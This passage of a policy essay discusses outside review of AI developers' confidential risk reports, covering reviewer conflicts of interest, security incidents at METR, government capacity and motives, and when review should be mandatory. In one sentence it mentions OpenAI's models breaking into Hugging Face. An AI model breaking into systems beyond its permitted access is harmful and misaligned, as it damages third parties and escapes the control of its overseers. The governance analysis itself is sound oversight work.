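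McDonald (2026), the minister responsible, said that officials had learned of Clifford's move on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The public learned of the role on 2 September, and Clifford decided to resign from ARIA four days later. Officials had thought the conflict was manageable while only they knew about it, but it became untenable within a week of becoming public.

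Few people understand both AI and government, so more reviewers are likely to move to AI developers. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. A rule that barred anyone who had read a developer's confidential plan from working for its competitors for a year or two would help, but it would also make reviewers harder to recruit.

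### Leaks and weak or self-interested governments

Every additional reader could leak a plan or have it stolen. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a nonprofit holding secrets from four leading developers is an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. The risk is a good reason to have reviewers read the most sensitive pages on the developer's premises, but not to refuse review.

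Governments may also lack people who can recognise a bad plan. California's confidential summaries go to an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee had to ask the minister what requirements there were to report such incidents. Giving documents to an agency that can't assess them may do harm, because the company can then tell the public that the government has seen everything.

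A more worrying possibility is that officials will understand the plan and want the technology for themselves. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer in that position has reason to fear telling the government when it expects to build something far more powerful. Legislators could reduce the danger by directing plans to an agency that neither buys nor uses AI, and by forbidding it to share them with the armed forces. Such a rule might not hold in an emergency. But withholding the plan from every government leaves control of the technology with a few unelected executives.

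Confidential disclosure also gives the public no say. Byrne argues that his committee needs the evidence to judge the risks to its constituents, and the committee could act on their behalf. But if it read the full report and did nothing, voters wouldn't know which risks it had decided to accept. The committee could at least publish its verdict, as bank regulators do with living wills, and the company could publish a list of the outsiders who have read its plan.

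### Whether review should be mandatory now

Karnofsky welcomed the move towards outside review, but Anthropic's new policy doesn't require it for most risk reports. Anthropic's stated reason is that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work, so the company is treating the reviews as an experiment. That fits Karnofsky's broader view that companies harm themselves when they commit to requirements before knowing whether they can meet them. A mandatory review with a 30-day target could also become a formality if the only qualified reviewer was busy.

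This was a reasonable position in February. Since then, METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports, found real faults, and developed ways to describe evidence it can't reveal. Anthropic has also made the work easier to divide by letting reviewers take different sections. In its analysis of the rewrite, GovAI observed that risk reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. That remains true of any section that hasn't had outside review.

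A more basic problem with the trigger is that METR and Anthropic might disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. A company that wrongly concluded its model had not crossed it would also escape the duty to have anyone check. Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Each change may have been sensible, but outsiders can't be confident about when the duty will apply.

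A simpler rule would require a review of every risk report with significant redactions, whatever the company thinks of its models. With a report every three to six months, that would mean two to four reviews a year. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this without changing the policy by requesting a review each time.
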